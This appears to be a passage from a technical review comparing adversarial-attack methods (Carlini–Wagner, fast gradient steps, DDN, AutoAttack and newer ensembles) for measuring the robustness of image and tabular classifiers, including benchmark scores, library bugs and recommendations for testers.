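The averages for the Carlini–Wagner attack, single fast gradient steps and repeated steps are calculated here from five scores each. The Carlini–Wagner attack clearly beat a single step and also beat Foolbox's version of DeepFool, which averaged 41. On the undefended and adversarially trained models, it came within about two points of DDN, which adjusts the perturbation's length after every step. Repeated fast gradient steps still did slightly better than the Carlini–Wagner attack on all five models.

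The choice of library mattered more than the choice between these two methods. The other Carlini–Wagner implementations averaged 79 in Foolbox, 78 in CleverHans, 69 in ART and 65 in Torchattacks. Switching from AdvLib to Torchattacks would lower the average by 17 points, compared with the 11-point difference between AdvLib's version and DDN.

### What the shorter search changes

The Carlini–Wagner attack usually takes 10,000 steps for each value of *c*, but Cinà and colleagues reduced this so that the whole search fitted into 2,000 passes. If nine values of *c* share 1,000 steps equally, each gets about 111, far fewer than the 1,000 or so that Adam usually needs.

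The benchmark otherwise kept each library's default settings, so the attack often used a learning rate meant for a much longer search. Tuning might have raised its score.

These results therefore cover only Carlini–Wagner runs of 1,000 steps or fewer, not a full run of 90,000 steps. A full run might find closer examples than the best-known curve, because every attack behind that curve was limited to 2,000 passes. But a tester with only 2,000 passes per image has little reason to choose Carlini–Wagner over DDN in L2 or Auto-PGD in L∞.

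Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient or use only its direction, and most shrink their steps during the search. The fast gradient methods have the first feature. The Carlini–Wagner attack usually has a fixed learning rate, so it lacks the second. The comparison doesn't establish that either feature improves an attack, since nobody added or removed one feature at a time.

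### Faults in the libraries

Some of the faults the benchmark exposed crash the program, so a tester will notice them. Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes if an image's label equals the number of classes. The original code for the 2019 boundary attack crashes unless every starting image fools the model, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN can crash during its projection step.

Faults that only weaken an attack are more dangerous, because they make the model look robust. ART's Auto-PGD uses five random starts by default where the original uses one, so it uses up its passes on large budgets and never reaches the small ones. Its L1 score on CIFAR-10 was 26, compared with 90.9 for the original. ART's Carlini–Wagner attack computes the gradients of two logits separately when one backward pass would do. In L2 on the undefended model, it made only 475 forward passes and scored 84.8, while AdvLib's version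 made about 1,000 and scored 96.0.

An attack's original code is not always a safer choice than a library's version. On ImageNet in L∞, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1 and AdvLib's version scored 97. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the logit ratio.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues connect these faults to regulation in a follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025). The European AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but a model that is easy to fool could be certified if it is tested with a weak implementation of an attack. The researchers advise testers to audit an implementation before relying on it.

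### Tabular data

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on tabular data such as loan applications, seems at first to favour the fast gradient methods. It tests five attacks on 11 datasets, against logistic regression and three kinds of neural network. It scales numerical features to between 0 and 1 and uses random noise as a baseline.

A single fast gradient step often did as well as repeated steps, as theory predicts for logistic regression, a linear model. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded almost every time against three of the four models on a dataset of electricity prices, but on some other datasets it did little better than random noise.

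He and colleagues attribute this to differences between datasets and models. A simpler explanation is that the attack ran too few updates, only ten for each of ten values of *c*. Any failure against logistic regression also suggests this, because the attack has no distance limit and the decision boundary is flat.

The benchmark also reports the smallest changes for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On census data, its average L2 distance was between 0.00 and 0.13, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for DeepFool. But these averages appear to include failed attempts. Against logistic regression on a dataset of speech sounds, the attack changed 0% of the features and had an average distance of zero, so it had returned the rows essentially unchanged. An unchanged row cannot fool a model that classified it correctly.

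The paper also reports a distance for a fast gradient method that its stated budget rules out. The same dataset has five features, and the budget lets each change by at most 0.3, so no perturbation can be longer than 0.67 in L2. The reported average for projected gradient descent against logistic regression is 1.27. Either the attack had a larger budget than the paper states, or the code did not enforce the budget. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence about which attack finds smaller changes.

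### AutoAttack and newer ensembles

AutoAttack has become the standard test at a single perturbation budget. It runs four attacks in sequence: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the logit ratio, FAB, and Square, which makes random changes and needs no gradients. Only images that the model still classifies correctly after one attack go on to the next, so the number of passes rises with the model's robustness. In the July 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack took from under 200 to more than 7,500 passes per image.

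AutoAttack has no settings to tune, which makes results easy to compare, but it gives only one point on the distance curve. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks that give the whole curve using a fixed number of passes. Their method starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever new attack, or extension of one already chosen, most improves the average area score per pass. They built the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

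The pool of attacks included DDN, FMN, ALMA, σ-zero, PDGD, PDPGD and APGDmin, but not the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the study can't show whether that attack would have improved an ensemble. The best single attack isn't always useful in an ensemble. DDN led the L2 ranking in the earlier benchmark, but the method never selected it for an L2 ensemble, selecting ALMA, PDGD and two versions of APGDmin instead.

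The results on the 13 held-out models were:

| | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack: average area score | 97.8 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| Ensemble, 4,000 passes: average area score | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Ensemble, 12,000 passes: average area score | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Models on which 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Models on which 12,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack | 13 | 12 | 10 |

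The area scores favour the ensembles in two ways. The best-known curve comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and AutoAttack did not contribute to it. Scionis and colleagues also approximated AutoAttack's curve by running the attack at ten budgets and drawing straight lines between the results. Most of the differences in score are under two points, so these advantages could matter.

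A comparison at AutoAttack's usual budgets avoids both problems. In L2, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models even with 4,000 passes. With 12,000, they lowered the measured robust accuracy by a further 1.5 percentage points on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet model. In L1, the average gain was 0.6 points. In L∞, AutoAttack remained stronger by 0.2 points. The evidence for replacing AutoAttack is good in L2 but weak in L∞.

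All the attacks in the pool need gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles do not reliably test models that mask their gradients. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem because it includes Square, which works without gradients.

### When the curves cross

The choice of ε can also affect which of two defences looks better. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Some of this movement may be noise. At very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, and at very large ones nearly every model's accuracy under attack is close to zero, so small differences can change the order.

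Other reversals are larger. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a model trained only on L∞ perturbations had 71% robust accuracy, compared with 59% for a model trained on L1, L2 and L∞ together. At larger budgets, the model trained on all three is more robust.

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues use the area under each model's curve. If the attack succeeds on every image, this area equals the average smallest distance, with images that the model already misclassifies counted as zero. They divide it by the area for an imaginary model whose distance on each image is the largest of any model in the comparison. The two models above score almost the same, 59.5 and 60.4. Like a result at a single budget, the area does not show that the curves cross, so it should accompany the curve.

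The choice of norm can affect a model's ranking even more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first in L∞ was 16th of 20 in L2, and the model that ranked first in L1 was 16th in L∞.

A partial test can sometimes settle a comparison. More passes can only lower a measured curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older model's after 12,000, finishing the test will not reverse the order. This holds only for the ensemble in use, because a stronger attack might still lower the older model's curve.

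### Which attack to use

For each kind of test, the evidence favours a different method:

| Purpose | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check of an undefended model, any wrong class | One fast gradient step | At least 99% success in 2016 with a search over ε |
| L∞, one budget | AutoAttack | Slightly stronger than the 2026 ensemble |
| L∞, whole curve | Auto-PGD with a search over ε, or the 2026 ensemble | Highest scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
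| L2, one attack | DDN | Highest score on CIFAR-10, level with Auto-PGD |
| L2, several attacks | The 2026 ensemble | Beat AutoAttack on the curve and at one budget |
| L1 | PDPGD or Auto-PGD, or the 2026 ensemble | Scores of 93 and 91 on CIFAR-10, 97 and 98 on ImageNet |
| L0 | σ-zero | Scores of 98 on CIFAR-10 and nearly 100 on ImageNet |
| One chosen class, smallest change | Carlini–Wagner with a full-length search | Reached every target in 2016, usually at the smallest distance |

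The last row relies on the oldest evidence. Later image benchmarks count any wrong class as a success, even when a search targets a particular one, so they do not show which attack is best at reaching a chosen class. In 2016, the Carlini–Wagner attack had its largest advantage over repeated gradient steps on this task. When the target was the least likely ImageNet class, its average L∞ distance was 0.01, compared with 0.03 for repeated steps. A tester who cannot run a full-length search can use repeated steps, which still reached that class on 98% of images.
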